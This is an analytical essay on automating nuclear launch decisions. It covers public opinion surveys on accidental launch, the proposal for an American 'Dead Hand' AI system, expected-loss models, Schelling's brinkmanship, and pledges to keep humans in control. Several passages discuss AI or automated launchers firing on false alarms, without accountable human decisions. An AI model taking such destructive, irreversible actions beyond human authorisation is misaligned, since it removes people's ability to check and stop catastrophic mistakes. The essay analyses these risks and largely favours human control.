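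Many Americans don't know which countries have nuclear weapons. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 American adults in July 2026, 77% correctly named the United States, 39% named Britain and 33% named France. Most probably could not describe a false alarm at NORAD. Someone who doesn't know that Britain has nuclear weapons might still remember a documentary about Petrov, because a dramatic story is easier to remember than a list of countries.

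The arithmetic limits how much of the 13-point effect the false alarms could directly explain. Let *k* be the share of respondents who know of at least one. Let *g* be the number of points by which automation raises their estimate of a mistaken launch, and *g*₀ the rise among everyone else. The average rise is then

*k* × *g* + (1 − *k*) × *g*₀ = 13.

If knowledge of the alarms were the only source of the effect, *g*₀ would be zero and *g* would be 13/*k*. If half the public knew of an alarm, automation would have to raise those people's estimates by 26 points, which is possible. If only a fifth knew, it would have to raise their estimates by 65 points, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that a fifth know of an alarm, and that automation raises their estimates by 20 points and other people's by 11.25. The average is again 13, but it would still be 11.25 if nobody had heard of the alarms,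 so knowledge of them would account for less than two points of the effect.

These shares are invented, and the calculation leaves out whatever people absorbed from films or friends. But it shows that a few well-informed respondents could not have produced the whole effect. There is also no sign that they produced much of it in the public samples, where Schwartz and Horowitz found no consistent link between the effect and self-rated knowledge of international relations. This is only weak evidence, because nobody asked respondents about the false alarms.

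People who don't know the details may still have taken in the news. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham found that the general public formed its views from events reported in the media, and found no evidence that opinions spread down from experts. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were such events. A reader might have forgotten NORAD and the numbers of missiles within a month but kept the impression that a computer had once nearly started a war. A quiz about names and dates would not detect that impression. It would be better to ask people whether a warning system has ever reported an attack that was not happening.

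### Fear of armed machines without a nuclear record

People also expect accidents from weapons that played no part in the Cold War alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in which Americans already tended to regard autonomous weapons as accident-prone. Most of the debate about these weapons concerns drones and other conventional arms, and people can imagine a drone attacking the wrong person without knowing about a false missile warning. If the same distrust extends to nuclear launchers, it could explain the British result without the false-alarm record. The study does not show how much of the result it explains, because a high estimate for machines is hard to interpret without knowing how accident-prone people think soldiers are.

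In 2025 Gallup found that Americans under 40 were more likely than others to say that AI would make national security risks worse, while those aged 65 and older were more optimistic. The older group were adults when newspapers reported the NORAD alarms, before anyone in the younger group was born. If memories of those alarms were a major source of worry about military computers, we would expect the older group to be more worried. But older and younger people differ in many other ways, and the question was not about accidental launch. Women, Democrats and people who do not use AI were also more worried, which suggests that politics and familiarity with AI influence worry more than memory does.

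The same survey shows how easily opinions about military AI can change. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed the development of AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%. A weapon is no less likely to malfunction because a rival has it too, so some people who were reluctant at first evidently cared more about other things. Their support doesn't show that they thought the weapons were reliable, however, since a person might expect accidents and still want to keep up with China.

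Polls from September 2026 show much wider alarm about AI, though their questions were not about nuclear launch. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. If Schwartz and Horowitz repeated their experiment now, a larger gap between the computer and Putin might only reflect this newer alarm.

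People can also fear military AI without following how armies use it. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans in a September 2026 survey had heard "a lot" about the use of AI in their country's war with Iran. The article also mentions another poll in which over 60% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone. If people can worry this much about AI while knowing so little about its use in a current war, they can also distrust an automated launcher without knowing about a 1979 software test at NORAD.

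General concern about nuclear weapons does not follow the false-alarm record either. In a poll of 1,148 American adults in autumn 2025, YouGov found that 84% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons, 80% about Russia, 49% about the United States and 30% about Britain. The best-documented false alarms are American, but people were most concerned about North Korea, whose warning system hardly features in the history of false alarms. They were presumably thinking about who might use the weapons deliberately. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reports that 46% thought a nuclear war involving the United States was likely within ten years. Without a question about causes, that figure does not show how many feared an attack and how many feared a mistake.

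The 85 experts in Onderco and Zutt's (2021) survey are far more likely than the public to know about the false alarms, because writers on automation cite them constantly. The record may therefore contribute much to expert fear and very little to public fear, even though the two groups reach similar conclusions. But knowing the record does not always lead to fear, since Tertrais studied much the same incidents as the pessimists and found them reassuring.

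### Near misses and machine errors

Learning about a false alarm may make someone more afraid or less. Psychologists have studied this by looking at near misses, in which a disaster fails to happen partly by chance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners. In one version the mission went well. In another, a design fault nearly ruined it, but the spacecraft happened to be in a favourable position relative to the sun. In a third, the position was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost. People's judgments of the manager after the near miss were much closer to those after the success than to those after the loss, although the manager had made the same decisions in every version.

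On that evidence, a list of false alarms might comfort people, because they all ended well. But later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), mostly about hurricanes, showed that the effect of a near miss depends on how it is described. It reassured people when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but not when they saw it as one that almost happened. The false alarms have been described both ways. Hart and Goldwater told the Senate that the United States had not been close to war in June 1980. Newspapers call Petrov the man who saved the world, which implies that the world nearly ended.

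A story about a false alarm includes both a machine that failed and a person who noticed, so it may reassure a reader about human control while making automation more frightening. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of mistaken use at 30% under Putin and 40% under the computer. After reading about Petrov, the reader might lower the first figure to 25% and raise the second to 45%. The average has not changed, but the gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. A survey that measured only general fear of accidental war would wrongly suggest that the story had no effect.

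Research on algorithms suggests that people may judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch a computer model make forecasts, a human make them, or both. Those who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it than on the human, even when the model had been more accurate. Readers who learned about the faulty chip of June 1980 might have judged warning computers in the same way and overlooked the many nights when the computers worked.

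Newspapers blamed the 1979 alarm on a person's mistake with a tape and the 1980 alarms on a computer chip. If the forecasting experiments apply, the 1980 reports should have damaged trust in computers more. But the experiments may not apply, because participants watched the errors happen and had money at stake in the next forecast. Someone reading about an old alarm didn't see it happen, has no money at stake, and can reasonably assume that engineers have replaced the equipment.

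Everyday experience may contribute more to this fear than the false-alarm record does. Almost everyone has seen a computer crash, and by September 2023 many people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice, which suggests that unfamiliarity also plays a part. Both explanations resemble those Schwartz and Horowitz gave for their prediction, and both would apply to people who had never heard of the Cold War.

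### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations by extending the British design. They would begin by asking a large sample which of several events had really happened, mixing true false alarms with invented ones to catch people who guess. They would hide these questions among others on unrelated subjects and also ask about films and everyday problems with software. Two weeks later, each person would read one of five texts of equal length, chosen at random:

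- An article on an unrelated subject.
- An accurate account of the 1983 alarm that stresses Petrov's experience and his superiors' chances to check.
- An equally accurate account that stresses his uncertainty and his belief that other officers would have reported an attack.
- A report of a recent software failure that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.
- A summary of *WarGames*.

Everyone would then read the Estonian scenario, with either Putin or a computer in control, and estimate the chance of mistaken use. The result of interest is how far a text changes the gap between the two versions:

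*D* = (*A*₁ − *H*₁) − (*A*₀ − *H*₀).

Here *A* is the average estimate with the computer in control, and *H* is the average with Putin in control. The subscript 1 marks people who read the text, and 0 those who read the unrelated article. Looking at *A* and *H* separately would show whether a false alarm makes people more afraid of the computer, more confident in the human, or both.

A study of this kind needs many more people than Schwartz and Horowitz had. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the earlier calculation, *D* has a standard error of 2 × 28/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in each of the ten groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 6.5 points, half the original effect, the study needs a standard error of about 2.3. This requires about 580 people per group, or 5,800 in all, compared with 800 in the first British study.

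The randomly assigned texts would show whether information about the false alarms can create the fear, but not whether it did so in the past, because people might react strongly to a story they had never heard before. To investigate the past effect, researchers would look at people who read the unrelated article. If the gap between the computer and Putin were as large among those who recognised none of the real alarms as among those who recognised several, the public's direct knowledge of the record could not be the main source of the gap. A larger gap among those who recognised several would be harder to interpret, since worried people may go looking for such stories. The record would be a much more plausible cause if the account of 1983 also widened the gap among people who had not known about the alarms but hardly changed it among people who had.

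Films and headlines reach people differently from a text in a survey, because people choose them, discuss them and forget them. Researchers could track their effect by asking the same people the same question every few months. They would then already have earlier answers to compare against when a new film about nuclear automation came out or a government disclosed another false alarm. Nobody had such answers from before the false alarm of November 1979.

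## Accident risk weighed against deterrence value

A government might accept a higher risk of accidental launch if automation brought enough benefit. Supporters of an American Dead Hand think it would prevent an attack by guaranteeing retaliation. Critics think no such benefit could justify the danger. The economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear threats suggests that the danger itself may be useful because it frightens opponents into giving way.

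### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that the United States designed its nuclear command system to face missiles launched from deep inside the Soviet Union, which would leave leaders enough time to react. They think new Russian and Chinese weapons are taking that time away. Schwartz and Horowitz give hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones as examples. If such weapons killed the president or cut communications before anyone gave an order, the United States might not retaliate. An enemy who expected this would have more reason to attack.

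According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin's remedy is an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, using decisions that leaders had made beforehand. In their article *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which Air University reproduces, they admit that the idea "might seem unfathomable" and will remind readers of *Dr. Strangelove*.

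Deciding in advance would let a president consult advisers for weeks instead of deliberating for seven minutes. But the president would be deciding about a type of alarm, not the particular one that later occurred. A president who approved retaliation against an attack by 2,000 missiles would not have known that a faulty chip could cause a false warning of such an attack.

The argument about time also supports a more dangerous system than the name "Dead Hand" suggests. A system built in case the leaders are killed can wait for nuclear explosions before launching, as Perimeter did. Launch on warning, which is far more vulnerable to false alarms, is necessary only if the aim is to fire before the warheads arrive.

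Lowther and McGiffin seem to have both worries. In a follow-up about five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, they write that nobody knows whether a president could make a timely and accurate decision in the minutes after a detected launch or a nuclear explosion. They also point to China's and North Korea's growing arsenals and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and nuclear threats. These developments may make an attack more likely, but a larger enemy arsenal does not by itself leave a president less time to decide.

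A reply to the original proposal in War on the Rocks called it "a recipe for disaster". It accused Lowther and McGiffin of misunderstanding current trends, assessing the nuclear threat unrealistically and expecting too much of future automated systems.

A country can also secure retaliation without automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces, the weapons that could survive a first strike and retaliate. If submarines at sea can still fire days after an attack, and a survivor has the authority to order it, an attacker gains little by killing the president quickly.

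The value of automation therefore depends on how doubtful retaliation is without it. If an enemy already sees a 95% chance of retaliation, automation can add at most five percentage points. A country with a few vulnerable missiles and a much stronger enemy has more to gain. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to automate to be greatest for states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. A country in this position may also have few satellites and radars to check an alarm.

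### Always and never

In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Feaver described two requirements that every nuclear state tries to meet. The weapons must always work when legitimate leaders order their use, and they must never go off otherwise. Measures that help with one often make the other harder to meet. Locks and codes make unauthorised use less likely, but they could stop a crew from obeying a genuine order. Giving commanders the codes in advance solves that problem but makes unauthorised use easier.

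The "always" and "never" requirements resemble the choice between missed attacks and false alarms, but they apply to people as well as sensors. An officer could break "always" by refusing a genuine order, or "never" by firing without one. An automated launcher would do neither, and it would keep working after the leaders had died, provided that the attack had not destroyed the launcher or its communications.

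A launch caused by a false alarm is harder to classify. The leader authorised the rule and switched on the machine, so in a sense the launch followed an order. But the leader wanted to retaliate against an attack, and there was none. Feaver's "never" would mean very little if a general instruction given months earlier could make such a launch legitimate.

Critics of automation think "never" should take priority. Cox and Williams, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, are optimistic about AI in other nuclear work but insist that there should always be a "human in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons. Their reason is partly moral, since they want an accountable person to weigh the consequences. That objection would remain even if a machine made fewer mistakes than people. Schwartz and Horowitz also conclude that NATO countries should not automate launches, although their experiments suggest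 that an automated threat can work.

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, applies the same concern to systems that leave the final decision to a person. Kimball argued that AI would probably make miscalculation more likely, because the faster pace it allows could weaken human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. He did not estimate the risk. He quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. The speech is relevant here mainly because a country can keep its promise never to automate a launch and still let computers shape most of what its president sees.

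### When automation would pay

Each side is making a claim about expected losses, which a simple condition can express. Let *p* be the yearly rate of deliberate nuclear attacks on a country whose leaders control its weapons, and *p*′ the rate if it automates. Let *q* and *q*′ be the yearly rates of accidental launches in the same two cases, counting a leader's mistaken order as an accident. An attack causes a loss *D*, and an accidental launch causes a loss *M*, which includes any retaliation it provokes. The expected yearly loss is *p* × *D* + *q* × *M* under human control and *p*′ × *D* + *q*′ × *M* under automation. Automation therefore pays only if

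(*p* − *p*′) × *D* > (*q*′ − *q*) × *M*.

The left side is the fall in expected loss from attack, and the right side is the rise in expected loss from accident. Automation cannot reduce the rate of attack below zero, so the left side can never exceed *p* × *D*. If attacks are already very unlikely, even a perfect deterrent can prevent little, but it can still launch by mistake.

In an invented example, a country would be attacked once in 1,000 years on average, automation would halve that rate, and the country's leaders would launch by mistake once in 10,000 years. The table combines these figures with the false-alarm rates assumed earlier for three launch rules, and converts the yearly rates into expected numbers over 10,000 years.

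| Launch rule | Attacks prevented | Change in accidental launches | When automation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5 | +9,999 | Only if an attack costs about 2,000 times as much as an accident |
| Two sensors, with a shared cause behind one alarm in 100 | 5 | +99 | Only if an attack costs about 20 times as much as an accident |
| Two sensors that err independently | 5 | −0.5 | Always |

An accidental launch against a nuclear-armed country would probably bring retaliation, so it is hard to see how an attack could do 20 times as much harm as the accident. The result depends mostly on whether the sensors err independently. A supporter of automation who believes they do can accept the condition and still favour the automated system.

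The case for automation is stronger if the country switches it on only in a crisis, as the Soviet General Staff would have done with Perimeter. Suppose the chance of an attack during one dangerous month is 1%, and automation halves it, lowering the risk by half a percentage point. With two sensors that occasionally give false alarms from a shared cause, the chance of a false launch in an ordinary month is about 0.08%. If an attack and a false launch would be equally bad, automation reduces the expected loss unless the crisis makes such false alarms more than six times as common. With one sensor, the monthly chance of a false launch is about 8%, and automation increases the expected loss.

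Nobody knows whether automation would halve the chance of an attack, and it might even increase that chance. An enemy who feared a mistaken launch could try to disable the automated system first. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system did so during a tense crisis. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The players were not facing an automated launcher, and no real lives were at stake. But if automation gave an enemy more reason to strike first, *p*′ would exceed *p*, and the left side of the condition would be negative.

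Governments may also underestimate *M* by counting only their own citizens, because the first people an accidental launch would kill live in another country. The launching country would still suffer from retaliation, so this error matters most when its opponent has no nuclear weapons.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

So far the accident risk has counted only as a drawback, but it can also be a tool in brinkmanship, which means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk of nuclear war. If carrying out a nuclear threat would bring devastating retaliation, the target has good reason to think it is a bluff. Schelling's solution was that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that might cause one. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

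In one of Schelling's illustrations, two mountain climbers are tied together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump, which would kill them both. The other climber need not believe the threat. But if the first climber moves towards the edge, where either could slip, the danger is real and the second may give in. In another illustration, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

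The two stories describe different kinds of pressure. The driver without a steering wheel has committed to crashing if the other driver keeps going, while the climber at the edge has only created a risk. An automated launcher could both commit a leader to carrying out the threat and create a risk of firing by mistake.

Schwartz and Horowitz emphasise that automating nuclear launch can commit leaders to carrying out a threat. A computer can be set to launch even when a strike would be irrational. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls giving a computer this power perhaps the most extreme way for leaders to tie their own hands, because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Leaders can also make nuclear threats more credible by handing launch authority to military commanders, putting weapons on high alert, making public threats that would be embarrassing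 to abandon, or trying to seem mad. But Pauly and McDermott, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite on the psychology of brinkmanship, point out that somebody must still choose to use the weapons unless a doomsday machine already exists.

Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats can achieve much beyond self-defence. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied many cases and concluded that nuclear blackmail fails because nuclear threats made for offensive purposes are not believable. Sceptics cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Others, such as Matthew Kroenig, think nuclear coercion can work. If the sceptics are right that these threats fail because they lack credibility, automation is worrying because it might make them credible.

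### The risks of defying and complying

A threat works by making it safer to comply than to defy. An automated commitment to launch adds risk only for a target that crosses the red line, but the possibility of an accident also endangers a target that complies. If a launcher were so unreliable that it would probably fire whatever NATO did, NATO would gain almost no safety by backing down.

Let *c* again be the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line, and *a* the chance of mistaken use if it does not. Backing down lowers the risk by *c* − *a*. If nuclear use would cause a loss *N*, and abandoning Estonia would cost *V*, a government that compares expected losses backs down when

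(*c* − *a*) × *N* > *V*.

The MPs in the third British study estimated both risks for each version of the threat. The averages come from Schwartz and Horowitz, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Putin in control | Computer in control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of mistaken use if NATO does not | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Risk that NATO avoids by backing down | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

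On average, MPs did not think NATO would gain more safety by complying if a computer controlled the launch decision than if Putin did. If abandoning Estonia were 12% as bad as nuclear use, an MP who reasoned from these averages would back down if Putin controlled the decision but not if a computer did.

The small fall could easily be due to chance. The averages of the MPs' individual changes give a fall of about 1 point instead of 1.3. If each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, as the earlier calculation assumed, and the errors are independent, plausible values range from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 4.5, so a modest increase in leverage remains possible.

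Some MPs may have read the first question as asking only about deliberate use. If so, the total risk of defiance also includes an accident, and backing down lowers that risk by (1 − *a*) times the figure they gave. The reduction is 28.4 points with Putin in control and 28.1 with the computer. Both are much larger than before, but automation again does not increase the reduction.

The public's answers in the first study fit the same pattern. Automation raised the estimated risk of crossing the line by 12.3 points and the estimated risk of a mistake by over 13, so it did not increase the safety gained by complying. Yet the public was more inclined to back down. The experiments therefore support the view that automated threats can be effective, but they do not support a simple account in which people compare the two risks and choose the smaller one.

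### Whether backing down would switch the system off

In Schelling's example, a climber escapes the danger by giving in, because the other climber then steps back from the edge. Accident risk puts pressure on an adversary in the same way, provided that the risk ends when the adversary complies.

Suppose an automated launcher has a 2% chance of firing by mistake in each month that it is switched on. If NATO resists for a year and the launcher stays on throughout, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. If NATO concedes at once and Russia switches the launcher off after a month, the chance is only 2%, so the accident risk gives NATO a strong reason to concede. If Russia leaves the launcher on for the year whether or not NATO concedes, conceding does not reduce the accident risk.

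The story respondents read contained no promise to switch the system off. If NATO backed down, Russian troops would still be in Estonia, and Putin would still want to keep NATO's aircraft away from them. He might leave the launcher on for months, or use it to support another demand. MPs therefore had little reason to expect that staying out of Estonia would remove the risk of an accident.

The political scientist Reid Pauly stresses that the target of coercion must believe it will be punished if it refuses and spared if it complies. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. It is difficult to establish both beliefs, because steps that make a threat more convincing can make the promise of restraint less convincing. Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma.

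An automated launcher makes this dilemma worse. It commits a leader to fire when NATO crosses the line, but it does not stop that leader from ordering a strike when NATO has complied. If it fired by mistake, it would also punish a target that had done what the leader demanded. Even a sincere promise to switch it off would be as hard to prove as the system's existence.

The MPs already had little assurance with Putin in control, since they saw a 26.3% chance of mistaken use even if NATO stayed out. To use automation effectively, a coercer would have to lower that figure, perhaps by adding a human veto or a long delay. But a veto would weaken the commitment, and a delay would give NATO time to destroy the launcher or persuade Putin to stop it.

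### Why MPs still backed down

One explanation mentioned earlier is that MPs were less certain about the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that people unsure whether God exists should believe anyway, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. An MP might accept the limited loss from abandoning Estonia to avoid even a small chance of nuclear catastrophe.

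Uncertainty by itself does not change an expected loss. An MP who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should expect the same loss as one who is sure it is 40%. The explanation works only if MPs are especially averse to unknown odds or focus on the worst case. It must also account for why they worried more about the worst case after defying the threat than after complying, since an unpredictable computer might fire in either case.

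Schwartz and Horowitz's other explanation is that an automated threat gives MPs an excuse to back down. They draw on research by Levendusky and Horowitz, who found that new information makes it easier for leaders to justify backing down from a promise. In the formula, the excuse would reduce *V*, the cost of abandoning Estonia, without changing either risk. This explanation fits the MPs' figures well, but it does less to explain the public's greater caution in the first study, because ordinary citizens do not have to defend their choices to voters.

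Belief in the threat explains part of the public's reaction. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that higher credibility accounts for over 25% of the link between automation and effectiveness in that study.

Respondents may have expected automation to make a war worse rather than more likely. The questions covered only whether Russia would use any nuclear weapons, not how many. People may have thought that Putin could stop after a single strike, while a computer might continue and nobody could negotiate with it. That would make *N* larger and increase the value of backing down, even if *c* − *a* stayed the same. MPs may also have felt more responsible for a launch that followed automatically from their own decision than for one that Putin chose. The surveys had no questions about either possibility.

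Even if automation makes a threat more effective, it may not be worth the risk to the country that uses it. Suppose, generously, that the MPs' nine-point shift meant that NATO was nine points more likely to give in, and that automation raised the chance of an accident by the 1.6 points that MPs estimated. Automation would then be worthwhile only if the value of the concession were more than 18% of the loss from an accidental launch. If the increase in accident risk were instead the public's estimate of 13 points, the concession would have to be worth over 140% of that loss. These figures are perceptions of risk, not measurements, but they show how easily a plausible rise in accident risk can outweigh a modest gain in leverage.

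Desperate leaders might still accept the risk of an accident in exchange for deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz mention a country that is losing a conventional war and gambles on recovering its position. Its leader might expect to be overthrown or killed after a defeat and give little weight to the extra danger for everyone else. They add that rulers who distrust their own armed forces may be more believable when they claim to have handed control to a machine.

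### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain, France and China have made political promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but no treaty binds them to do so. In 2022 the American, British and French governments told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz call this agreement informal and want more nuclear-armed states to join a legally binding one.

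Russia inherited Perimeter but has made no comparable commitment. India has endorsed the principle. Its delegate told the United Nations in October 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", as quoted in the Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*.

Governments that accept the principle of human control do not always support efforts to formalize it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the adoption of a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea, but not China.

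The three Western governments may have objected to the scope of the text, which covers entire command systems, not just the decision to launch, and calls for human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Their votes show how difficult it would be to turn a principle that most nuclear powers accept into a rule that all of them would sign, but they are not evidence that the three want automated launchers. General Assembly resolutions like this one are not legally binding.

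National law adds a small constraint. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A stricter bill, introduced in Congress in 2023, would have barred federal spending on any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it never passed. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that members of a future treaty should also write the ban into domestic law. A leader who wanted an automated launcher would then have to break or change that law, though this would be a weak barrier in a country where the leader controls the courts and parliament.

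Diplomacy in 2026 produced more discussion than new rules. Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) that the latest NPT review conference ended in May without a consensus. In October, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research prepared to open a forum on the military uses of AI. The centre that runs the forum has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including Russia, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). The funding is a small sign that Russia is willing to talk, but it does not commit Russia to human control.

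Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that by December, speakers were warning that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. They spoke at a forum held before the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so its members cannot directly regulate any nuclear launcher.

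A binding agreement would also be very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a few lines of code could turn a system that recommends a launch into one that orders it. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that verification may be impossible, but they think a formal promise would still help because a state caught breaking it would face harsher consequences. They also suggest that governments announce in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state that builds an automated launcher.

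### Whether public fear could restrain governments

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the public's expectation of accidents could reduce support for automated launchers. This would restrain a government only if officials cared what the public thinks about nuclear weapons. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Atomic responsiveness*, surveying British members of parliament and government employees who worked on policy in Britain and the United States. The researchers asked respondents to imagine themselves as national security advisers and varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike in a fictional poll.

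In one scenario, Iran had used chemical weapons against British or American troops, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. Respondents chose between a nuclear response and a conventional one that would do less damage to civilians but was less likely to destroy Iran's chemical weapons. In the version with high public support, 81% of citizens had backed nuclear retaliation before the attack. When the public favoured a nuclear strike, all the groups were significantly more willing to support one, and they also thought their country's leader was more likely to order it.

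Public opinion had less influence on retaliation for a North Korean nuclear attack. It affected the British government employees but made no significant difference to the British parliamentarians or the American employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations become more important once someone has broken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

These results suggest that public fear could plausibly influence officials, but they concern the use of nuclear weapons, not the design of a launch system. Officials also paid less attention to the public when considering retaliation, which is the purpose of a machine like Perimeter. A government could present such a machine as purely defensive because it would act only after an enemy attack. Public opposition might have more effect on a launcher like the imaginary Russian one, which would use nuclear weapons first in response to conventional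 forces.

Public fear may also be less firm than it looks. The British respondents were judging an enemy's machine, not one of their own. In the Gallup survey described earlier, Americans became more willing to develop AI weapons when they imagined that other countries already had them. A government that wanted an automated launcher could argue that Russia already has one.

Citizens can object only to a system they know about. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a government could automate a launch system through software changes that few people would notice. A state that wanted to use an automated launcher for coercion could not hide it as easily, because the target has to know about the threat. In a democracy, voters would then hear about it too. Russian voters would have much less power to stop it.

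In the third scenario from Smetana and colleagues, India threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and officials in all the groups found the threat more credible if the Indian public supported it. A leader whose citizens oppose nuclear use may therefore find it harder to make a convincing threat. Automation would give such a leader a way around this, because a launcher that is already switched on does not need public approval at the moment of decision.

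The same leader could benefit from fear in the target country. If British voters thought a Russian computer might fire by mistake, they might press their government to accept Russia's terms to prevent a launch, whether or not Russia would then switch the computer off.
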